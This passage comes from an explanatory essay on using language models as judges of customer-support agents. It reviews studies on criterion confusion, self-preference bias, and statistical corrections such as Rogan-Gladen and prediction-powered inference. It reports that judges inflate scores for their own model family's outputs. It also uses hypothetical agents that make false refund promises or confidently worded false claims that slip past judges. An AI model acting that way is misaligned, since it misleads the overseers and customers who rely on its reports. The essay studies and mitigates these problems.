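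Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested for leaks using 18 kinds of edit, each of which should damage only certain qualities of a text. In one example, a summary said that Josh wanted a tablet and that his friend recommended other brands over Apple. The researchers changed it so that the friend called Apple the best brand. The new sentence is false but perfectly grammatical. The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell after two of the edits:

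| Edit | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting the source | 3.68 | 2.80 | 2.78 |
| Adding spelling mistakes | 1.22 | 3.27 | 3.65 |

When a text was changed to contradict its source, its grammar score fell about three-quarters as much as its consistency score. Damaging the grammar had less effect on the consistency score. GPT-4 was better at detecting relevant damage but worse at ignoring irrelevant damage. Longer definitions of each criterion barely helped, and explicitly telling the judge to consider nothing else brought only slight, unstable improvements.

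Both models are old, but newer work still finds that judges confuse criteria. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how strongly 12 judges' scores for different qualities of an essay correlated, after accounting for real differences between the essays. The correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

Human raters may be no better. Their figures in the same study ran from 0.00 to 0.26 under one method of calculation and from 0.36 to 0.59 under another. According to the study, such comparisons depend too much on the method to be interpretable. An edit test avoids much of this difficulty because the shop knows exactly what it changed.

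*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how a judge's verdict on one criterion can shift with the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response is unchanged. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly uses judges that assess one criterion at a time. But a judge scoring only resolution still reads the apology in the response, so tone can still affect the score.

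Separate scores can also mislead when the shop adds them up. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, points out that some criteria only make sense if others are met. Suppose the kettle rubric gives one point for paying the refund and one for telling the customer when it will arrive. An agent that never pays but promises the money by Friday gets one point out of two for a false promise. The agent should get the second point only if it has earned the first.

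The edit test could also help explain why the model's satisfaction and outcome scores were so closely correlated in Hong and Potteiger's support chats. If editing a successful agent's replies to sound curt lowered the outcome score, at least part of the correlation would come from how the model scores.

### Surface cues in human labels

Companies usually validate a judge by comparing it with human labels, so the labels also have to reflect more than surface features. Chen and colleagues tested this by training simple programs on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short runs of characters. These programs could not assess whether an answer was correct or useful, but they still predicted which of two MT-Bench answers people preferred in 67.4% of 2,575 pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

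People agreed with each other on MT-Bench about 80% of the time, so a program that understands nothing closes more than half the gap between guessing and human agreement. Matching 70% of the votes is therefore very weak evidence that a judge responds to more than surface features. A judge that matches 80% does better than the program, but some of its agreement may still come from those same features.

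A longer, well-formatted answer is often more useful, so votes for such answers aren't necessarily wrong. But people may simply like them, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. Either way, matching the votes is weak evidence that a judge would detect an error in a short, plain answer or a false statement in a polished one.

Removing a surface cue can create a new one. RewardBench, another collection of paired answers, limited the length of the preferred answers so that a judge couldn't succeed by choosing the longer one. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench did better by including several styles of each answer, and the surface programs got only 54.7% right.

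The kettle shop's own labels could have the same weakness. Suppose its human raters mark 80 of 100 conversations as good, and 75 of those 80 end with the customer writing "thanks". Suppose 10 of the 20 bad conversations also end that way. A program that looks only for "thanks" would agree with the raters on 85 conversations. An LLM judge that also agreed on 85 might be assessing the whole of each conversation, or it might be detecting only the "thanks". Checking its scores on the 10 bad conversations that end with "thanks" would help to show which, but the shop would miss this if it reported only the overall agreement.

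## Judges that favour their own model's output

Some surface features of a text depend on which model wrote it. If the kettle shop's chat agent and its judge both run on Anthropic's Claude models, the judge is scoring replies much like those it would write. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the output of other models from the same developer. Both terms describe a pattern in scores, not a motive.

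If the Claude agent gives the best service, a Claude judge is correct to rank it first. This makes it hard to tell a correct preference from a biased one.

### Why a raw score gap proves little

Suppose a Claude judge gives the shop's Claude agent an average of 5.6 out of 7 and a rival agent, built on OpenAI's GPT, an average of 5.0. The gap could mean that the judge is fair and the Claude agent is 0.6 points better, or that the agents are equally good and the judge adds 0.6 to the scores of agents built on its own model family. Equal averages wouldn't rule out bias either, since the judge might be adding 0.6 to the score of an agent that is 0.6 points worse.

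Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that raw gaps can mislead badly. They took four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) and had a judge from each family compare answers from every pair of families, in both orders. That made 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family preference. The table gives the share of comparisons that Qwen's and Yi's answers won, with a tie counting as half a win:

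| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Wins for the family, according to its own judge | 62.0% | 49.7% |
| Average wins for the other families, according to the same judge | 46.0% | 50.1% |
| Raw gap | +16.0 | −0.4 |
| Wins for the family, according to the other three judges | 54.4% | 42.1% |
| Gap between its own judge and the others | +7.6 | +7.6 |

When different judges compared the same answers, the Qwen and Yi judges each rated their own family's answers 7.6 points higher than the other judges did. All four families got a higher rating from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. The raw gap makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge fair because the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly and Yi's poorly. The raw gaps correlated at 0.95 with the overall quality of each family's answers, so they mostly measured quality.

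*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used a similar comparison to measure self-preference in eight recent models, with 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In 200 simulated consultations, which are closer to support chats, the difference was 0.53 to 0.62 places. The true effect may be larger, because the seven other judges always included one from the same developer.

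Comparing different judges' scores for the same answer rules out differences in answer quality, but it doesn't show which judge is right. A model that knows about a rare drug interaction will mention it in its answer and give credit for it as a judge, while seven less knowledgeable judges may not. Researchers need an independent measure of quality before they can call the model's higher score for its own answer an error.

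### Adjusting for quality

One option is a gold judgment, an outside estimate of how good each answer is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract it from the judge's own verdict to get what they call the DBG score:

DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for the same answers

The gold judgments combine the votes of three models that were not being tested: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one test, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases. The gold figure was 54.5%, so Qwen had rated itself too low, and its DBG score, the difference between the two figures, was −2.2 points. Without the gold judgments, Qwen could only have been compared with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, and the gap would have suggested slight self-preference by one or both models. The method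 depends on the accuracy of the gold judgments, which matched human annotators on 74 of 100 test pairs.

A second option is to adjust for quality statistically. For Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, trained annotators scored 5,364 answers by nine models, and the same nine models scored them as judges. The researchers then fitted an equation that, in simplified form, is:

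judge's score = a + b × human score + s (if the answer is the judge's own) + f (if it comes from another model in the family)

Here a reflects how lenient the judge is, b reflects how closely its scores follow human ones, s is self-preference and f is family preference. In the paper's illustration, b is 0.8, s is 0.25 and a is zero. An answer that people score at 0.5 then gets 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 otherwise.

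GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive values for both s and f. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. These estimates depend on noisy human scores, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.28, though most scores were high, which lowers alpha. Adjusting for noisy scores removes only part of the difference in quality between models' answers, so a model that writes better answers can still appear to favour itself.

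### Comparing judges from two developers

A difference-in-differences needs neither human scores nor gold judgments, only a second judge from another developer. Suppose the kettle shop has a GPT judge score the same conversations as its Claude judge:

| | Claude judge | GPT judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude agent | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| GPT agent | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

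The Claude judge scores both agents higher than the other judge does, by 1.1 points for the Claude agent and 0.4 for the other agent. The difference between these gaps is 0.7 points. Subtracting cancels the agents' true quality, because both judges scored the same conversations, and any constant difference in strictness, because it affects both rows equally.

Bodhwani and colleagues applied this method to the 25 agents in the GAUGE study. Switching the judge from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised Claude agents' scores by 0.75 points relative to other agents' scores on the 7-point scale. The gain was 0.67 points with a second pair of judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. The bias is therefore a bigger problem for pass marks than for broad rankings. If the shop requires a 5 before it releases an agent, an extra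 0.75 would let through an agent that deserves 4.5.

The 0.75 doesn't show which judge is at fault. In the kettle table, the Claude judge could be adding 0.7 to the Claude agent, or the GPT judge could be adding 0.7 to the GPT agent. The first would make the GPT agent slightly better, while the second would make the Claude agent clearly better. The ranks that Bodhwani and colleagues published allow a rough check. This table averages them for each developer's agents, where 1 is the best of 25:

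| Ranked by | Six Claude agents | Three OpenAI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Database checks | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 |

Both judges ranked the Claude agents lower than the database checks did, and GPT-5.5 ranked them much lower. Some of the 0.75 may therefore come from GPT-5.5 underrating Claude. The judges also scored service and policy, so their rankings needn't match those from the database checks. Still, the table gives little sign that the Claude judge overrated Claude agents, since it put all three OpenAI agents at the top.

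A difference in how widely the judges spread their scores could also contribute. The Claude agents completed about 78% of their tasks and the others about 51%. If Opus 4.8 gives good agents higher marks and bad agents lower marks than GPT-5.5 does, switching to Opus 4.8 as the judge will favour the better group, regardless of which company built those agents. The equation used by Spiliopoulou and colleagues accounts for this through b, but a difference-in-differences does not.

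### How much of it is bias

Much of the concern about self-preference goes back to *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, choose the better of two summaries, and identify which of two summaries was their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and only 500 articles were needed to raise accuracy above 90%. Versions that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly.

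Summaries have no answer key, so some of the judges' preference for their own could have been deserved. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested judges on maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks, where a program can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, the researchers called a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

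Most of the preference was legitimate. On maths, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, the model still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. For example, a judge whose own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 comparisons might choose its own answer in all 960 and in 34 of the other 40. The answer would then be correct in 96.6% of the cases where the judge chose its own, even though the judge chose its own wrong answer 85% of the time.

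The same arithmetic may explain why studies disagree about whether better models are less biased. In the DBG study by Chen and colleagues, bias fell from 41.7 points for a tiny Qwen model to 2.1 for one with 14 billion parameters. That study counts all answers, including the many that a strong model gets right. In the study with answer keys, stronger models were more likely to choose their own answers when those answers were wrong. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of similar quality and found that the more capable of its 20 models were often no fairer, and sometimes less fair. It treated answers as equal if their average scores from two other models were within 0.25 points out of 10. But those two models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, so some of the paired answers probably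 differed in quality.

#### The January 2026 challenge

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies mistook guessing for harmful self-preference. Judges are probably close to guessing on questions they have already answered wrongly, and a judge that chose between two answers at random would pick its own wrong answer half the time.

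Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

self-preference = support for the judge's own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

In a test of only 20 maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% of being the better answer. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only 20 points were self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons reproduced from four earlier studies, this control, the comparison with other models' wrong answers, accounted for 89.6% of the measured bias on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

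With the control, the effect reversed on the 2024 news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as both judges, labelled which summaries were inferior, so I wouldn't treat this reversal as settled.

The average of 89.6% also combines judges that favoured themselves with judges that did the opposite. Llama 3.3 70B still had a 23-point preference for its own wrong answers on factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues accept that self-preference exists, but disagree with earlier work mainly about how large it is and which models have it. Part of this disagreement makes no practical difference to a shop, since a judge that passes its own agent's mistakes because it can't recognise them is just as misleading as one that passes them because they are its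 own.

### Yes-or-no rubrics

A precise rubric might seem to leave less room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with rubrics made of yes-or-no criteria. Some were fully checkable, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. The researchers took the criteria that an answer had failed, counted how often the judge wrongly passed them, and calculated a ratio:

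ratio = share of its own failures the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are the results for four of the 12 judges:

| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

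The bias persisted even when the criteria were checkable, but its size varied a lot. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is too uncertain to establish a bias. Its ratio on code was far higher, at 20, though it got 97% of its code verdicts right. If a judge wrongly passes 0.5% of other models' failures, a ratio of 20 means it wrongly passes 10% of its own.

GPT-5's bugs might also be subtler than other models' and so harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared code that was similarly hard to judge. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands, and zero in the easiest.

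On the instruction-following tasks, the bias was much smaller when the judge used yes-or-no criteria than when it chose between two answers. Asking for a single score worked about as well. A shop worried about self-preference therefore has a reason to score conversations one at a time. Written criteria alone may not help, since removing the rubric didn't weaken the bias in the study by Ansari and colleagues.

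### Possible causes

The most obvious explanation is that judges recognise their own output, and the 2024 study is not the only evidence for this. Pombal and colleagues asked open models whether they had written each piece of code. When a judge correctly identified its own code, its ratio was 1.88, compared with 0.72 when it didn't. Neither study proves that recognition causes the preference, because a distinctive style could make a text both easier to recognise and more appealing to the judge. Panickssery and colleagues also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference.

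A judge may also favour familiar text without identifying its author. Researchers measure familiarity with perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts each successive word. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned each token of other families' text. Adding token probability to the statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. This is consistent with familiarity being a major cause, but the researchers warn that it isn't proof. Familiarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of 1.48 on code among the outputs that were most predictable to the judges.

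Style is closely related to familiarity and easier to change. In the DBG study, another model rewrote both answers in the same style. The bias of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet had its final training as an assistant fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, then scored one another's choices. No model wrote any text, but a simple program could still identify which model had made a selection in half of cases, five times the rate expected by chance. When judges were not shown which model had made each selection, self-preference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. This result excludes two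 judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, but a separate analysis of all ten gave the same result.

The bias returned when the prompt told judges who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a 7-point scale, depending on the criterion, when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was attributed to "another language model". The effect was the same whether or not the label was true. Compared with hidden authorship, the "your own selection" label raised scores and the "another language model" label lowered them.

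When Ansari and colleagues labelled medical answers with the actual models' names, self-preference instead fell slightly, by 0.09 places. A model may not recognise a product name as its own, especially if the name is newer than its training data, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. This explanation is a guess, but either way the kettle shop has no reason to tell its judge which model wrote the replies.

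A simpler possibility is that a model makes the same mistake as a judge that it made as an agent. If the kettle agent misreads the refund policy and refunds a kettle the customer dropped, a judge built on the same model may misread the policy the same way. Hiding which model wrote the reply or changing its style wouldn't fix that.

### Why abstract criteria hide the bias

Every method of identifying an error needs an independent standard. For refunds, the shop can use its payment records to check whether its judge passes more failed refunds by the Claude agent than by the GPT agent. But no record shows whether the agent was considerate, so the shop has to rely on human raters, who disagree, or on other models, which may favour the same responses as the judge.

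Pombal and colleagues had no answer key for the medical conversations in their study, so they used the majority vote of five models as the reference. One of the five was GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Its ratio was 1.00, which suggests no bias. The ratio rose to 1.26 when the researchers removed its family from the vote, so the judge had appeared unbiased partly because it had helped to determine the reference.

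The bias also seems to be larger on some of the more subjective criteria. In the same medical conversations, self-preference was stronger on communication than on accuracy, and relatively weak on following instructions. GPT-5 favoured itself by about 4 points out of 100 overall. Customer experience depends heavily on communication, so a shop might see a similar bias, although none of these studies measured self-preference on real customers' ratings.

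What counts as bias can be unclear when the criterion is abstract. If a Claude agent words its promises cautiously and a Claude judge rewards caution, the agent will score higher with that judge than with one that rewards confidence. The shop can call this bias only once it has specified in its rubric how much caution it wants.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from another developer, which means a third developer when comparing a Claude agent with a GPT agent. If the shop compares two agents that run on the same model, the judge's bias matters less because it should be similar for both and mostly cancel out. The bias still matters for a pass mark, and Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking pass marks against a judge from another developer.

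Using a judge from a different developer can't remove preferences that models share. In GAUGE, the Claude judge ranked OpenAI's agents in the top three places, but the database checks ranked two of them much lower. Developers also sometimes train models on other models' output, so models from different developers aren't necessarily independent.

A panel of judges dilutes the bias of any one judge. If one of three judges adds 0.75 points to its own family's agent, the average rises by only 0.25. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, a majority vote of five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code from 1.78 to 1.29. The improvements on instruction following were too small to be certain.

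Panels work less well when their members make the same mistakes. In GAUGE, the average of four judges picked the worse of two similar agents 31% of the time, no better than Opus 4.8 alone. All four judges came from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the panel was not very diverse. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the mix of model families on their panel changed 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

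The evidence on whether longer reasoning reduces this bias is mixed. Chen and colleagues used tasks with answer keys and found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues used a stricter control and found that the benefit was inconsistent, and that Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on following instructions from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. It made fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them favoured its own output. Longer reasoning would still be worthwhile for most shops, unless they are comparing agents from different developers.

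Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average by having the judge compare answers on one quality at a time instead of overall. This needs only a change to the prompt, but it leaves about two-thirds of the bias. Rewriting every reply in a neutral style could reduce the bias further. That would be reasonable if the judge only has to check whether the agent gave the right refund date, but it would ruin a test of customer experience because it would remove the agent's tone, which is part of what the judge has to score.

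## Checking and correcting a judge before relying on it

A judge from another developer may be fairer, but the kettle shop still doesn't know how often that judge is wrong. To find out, the shop needs to get people to label some of its conversations and compare their labels with the judge's. The bank Nubank did this for its support agents, then ran live tests to see whether customers preferred the agent versions that its judge scored highly.

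### Narrow checks at Nubank

Gupta and colleagues gave their judge five yes-or-no checks for the agent that answers "Where is my card?", instead of asking whether the customer had a good experience. The checks cover failures to reissue a card, validation of what the customer entered, use of the delivery data, concise replies, and whether the agent fully resolved the problem.

Three operations analysts labelled each sample and wrote down their reasons, and the majority label counted as correct. A program called GEPA then tuned the judge's instructions. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, while GPT-5.1 read its mistakes alongside the analysts' reasons and proposed new wording. The researchers set aside 30% of the labelled samples to test the result, and report accuracy for four of the checks:

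| Check | Always giving the commonest answer | Handwritten prompt | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue failure | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Customer input | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

On delivery data, the handwritten prompt was barely better than giving the same answer every time. Tuning raised its accuracy from 58% to 73%, so it was still wrong more than a quarter of the time. The result for customer input looks better, but only 90 samples had labels for that check, so the test set had just 27. The tuned judge got 24 of them right, and always giving the most common answer would have got 21 right.

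Tuning also made different models agree more. On card reissue failures, the kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.75. This suggests the new instructions were clearer, but all seven models in the comparison came from OpenAI, and models can agree on a wrong answer.

*LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues' guide to using judges, lists 45 questions for developers to answer. Two are useful at this stage: whether the test set included hard cases, and what made the developers stop tuning. A team that keeps rewriting the prompt until its test accuracy looks good no longer has an independent test.

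### Whether the checks predicted customers' ratings

Nubank launched about ten versions of the card-delivery agent, each to 1% of customers at first. Versions with a lower failure rate, as measured by the judge, tended to have a higher tNPS, the customer survey score. The two best versions cut the failure rate by roughly 20 to 25 percentage points and raised tNPS by up to 37 points. Another version barely changed either measure. Gupta and colleagues call this a strong correlation but give no coefficient in the text.

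This is better evidence than most companies have, since it comes from real customers. But it is weaker than it looks, because ten versions is a small sample and the team used the same judge to drop unpromising versions before launch. The team therefore had no way to discover whether customers would have loved a version that the judge scored badly.

The versions also gained new abilities. The first could only search help articles and transfer customers to a person, while later ones could track a card and send a replacement. Customers who can get a new card in the chat are likely to be happier, and a judge that checks for reissue failures will find fewer. Both scores could therefore rise together even if the judge were useless for comparing two versions with the same tools. The switch from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the agent was a fairer test. Judged failures fell on every check except conciseness,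 and the live results also improved, but this is only one comparison.

Results from Nubank's other agents show that a drop in judged failures doesn't reliably predict the gain in tNPS. The debt agent's failure rate fell by 3.5 points, and its tNPS rose by 40. The credit-limit agent's failures fell by 15 points on one check and 11 on another, but its tNPS rose by 4.5. The kettle shop could use similar checks to choose which versions to test live, but it would still need to run those tests.

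### Correcting for known error rates

Labelled conversations also allow a shop to correct the judge's overall score. The shop needs two figures. Sensitivity is the share of resolved conversations that the judge marks as resolved, and specificity is the share of unresolved ones that it marks as unresolved. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

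true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the kettle shop's judge marks 80% of conversations as resolved, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1), or 0.40 / 0.55, which is 73%. Counting 1,000 conversations gives the same answer:

| | Judge: resolved | Judge: unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
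| Actually resolved | 691 | 36 | 727 |
| Actually unresolved | 109 | 164 | 273 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge wrongly passes 109 conversations and wrongly fails only 36, so it overstates the resolution rate. The same judge would understate the rate for a very good agent. If 95% of conversations were resolved, it would report about 92%, because there would be few failures to pass by mistake. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of 89%.

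The formula's denominator, 0.55 here, is called Youden's J. It is the factor by which a judge shrinks the gap between two agents, as in the comparison of judges at Meta. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. As J approaches 0, dividing by it turns small errors in the measured rates into large errors in the result.

The correction applies only to the overall rate. It shows that the judge passed about 109 bad conversations, but not which ones, so the shop can't use it to find the customers who are still owed money.

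### How certain the corrected rate is

The shop knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity only from a sample, which makes the 73% uncertain. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected rate as:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the judged rate over n conversations and θ is the corrected rate. The shop measured the specificity, q₀, on m₀ unresolved conversations, and the sensitivity, q₁, on m₁ resolved ones. The margin of error for a 95% interval is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. (The full method adds small adjustments for small samples.)

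Suppose the judge scores 10,000 conversations, and people label another 200 chosen at random, marking 145 as resolved and 55 as unresolved. The margin of error is about 8 points, so the true resolution rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 81%. Having the judge score another million conversations would barely narrow that range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels.

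The shop could also ignore the judge and count only the human labels. Of the 200 labels, 145 are "resolved", which gives 72.5% with a margin of about 6 points. The correction removed the judge's bias, but the corrected estimate is less precise than the one from the labels alone.

This is a common result. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score above about 0.85 on both before the correction can beat simple counting, and higher if most conversations succeed. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

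Lee and colleagues also give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected rate in that example is zero, so the interval can extend in only one direction. In their tests on Chatbot Arena, intervals averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

A better method starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data in general, including astronomy and ecology. For a success rate, a later version called PPI++ uses this formula:

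estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judged rate overall − judged rate in sample)

Suppose people mark 72.5% of the 200 sampled conversations as resolved. The judge marks 79% of the same sample and 80% of the other 10,000 conversations as resolved. The sample therefore seems slightly harder than usual, so the estimate should be a little above 72.5%. The original method always sets λ to 1, which gives 73.5%. PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, here about 0.68, which gives 73.2%.

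All four methods can use the same 200 labels, but their margins of error differ:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Correction with sensitivity and specificity | ±8.1 points |
| Human labels alone | ±6.2 points |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.9 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, the prediction-powered estimate has lower variance than the error-rate correction. If the judge is poor, PPI++ sets λ close to zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but not invalid.

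That guarantee requires the judge's predictions to be independent of the labels used to correct them. The shop therefore can't use the same 200 labels to tune the judge's prompt and then to correct its predictions, because the judge would look more accurate on those conversations than it is on others.

### How many human labels are needed

In the kettle example, combining 10,000 judged conversations with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 316 human labels would give without a judge. The judge saves the shop 116 labels, which is useful, but the shop still needs people to do the other 200.

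Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how large the saving can be. It depends on R², the square of the correlation between human ratings and the ratings predicted from the judge's scores. To match the precision of n* human ratings, a company needs at least:

n* × (1 − R²)

Judging more items cannot lower this minimum. If R² is 0.70, for instance, matching 200 human ratings takes at least 60. With 2,000 judged items it takes 65, so there is little point in judging many more.

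The formula gives a rough idea of what the correlations reported in earlier studies are worth:

| Judge and target | Correlation | Fewest human ratings to match 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, speakers' ratings of their own conversations | 0.32 | 180 |
| GPT-4.1, customers' ratings of support chats | 0.65 | 116 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, readers' satisfaction | 0.85 | 56 |

These are rank correlations, so the last column is approximate. The shop would have to estimate its own R² in a pilot study, and if that estimate were too high, the shop would collect too few labels.

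Kim also suggests assigning more human reviews to the kinds of conversation that the judge handles badly. With 500 items that the judge predicts well (R² of 0.8) and 500 that it predicts poorly (R² of 0.3), the best split is 33 reviews of the first kind and 61 of the second. The saving over an even split is usually small, at 12.9% in the most favourable case and about 2% in a more moderate one.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the human labels needed by more than half. Companies that run their agents on the best model available are the most likely to face this limit.

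Judges that pass too many failures save even less human labelling. *The RAT* (2026) added labels from GPT-4o mini to 200 human labels in a test of systems that search documents to answer questions. Because the judge had a high false-positive rate, even a large number of its labels could not replace a modest amount of human labelling.

All these methods adjust the judge's average to match the human labels, even if the labels are wrong. If the kettle shop's raters believe a false promise of a refund, the corrected rate will include their mistake. The labels for refunds should therefore come from the payment records.

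### Error rates that differ between agents

To save money, a shop might measure its judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new version of its agent. Suppose a new version resolves as many conversations as the old one, 73%, but words its false claims more confidently. The judge now catches only 40% of failures instead of 60%, so it marks 85% of conversations as resolved. Correcting this with the old error rates gives 83%, which makes the new version seem 10 points better even though it resolves no more conversations.

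Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real models. Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions by two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The exam has an answer key, so the true difference in accuracy was known:

| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | – |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
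| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, where it was close to guessing. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but exaggerated Gemma's lead. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and weakening any claim when J is low or differs between them. This isn't always enough, because in maths the two models were practically tied and J looked acceptable and similar for both, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 clearly behind.

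Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labelled conversations succeed more or less often than the rest, as they would if a shop labelled mainly complaints. The error-rate formula still works then, provided the judge makes the same kinds of error in both groups. A shop that labels a fresh random sample from each agent avoids both problems, and prediction-powered inference is then usually the better choice.

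### Putting different judges on one scale

Two judges can rank conversations identically but use different parts of the scale, so their scores can't be compared directly. If the kettle shop replaces its judge, its average score might fall from 8 to 6 even though the service hasn't changed.

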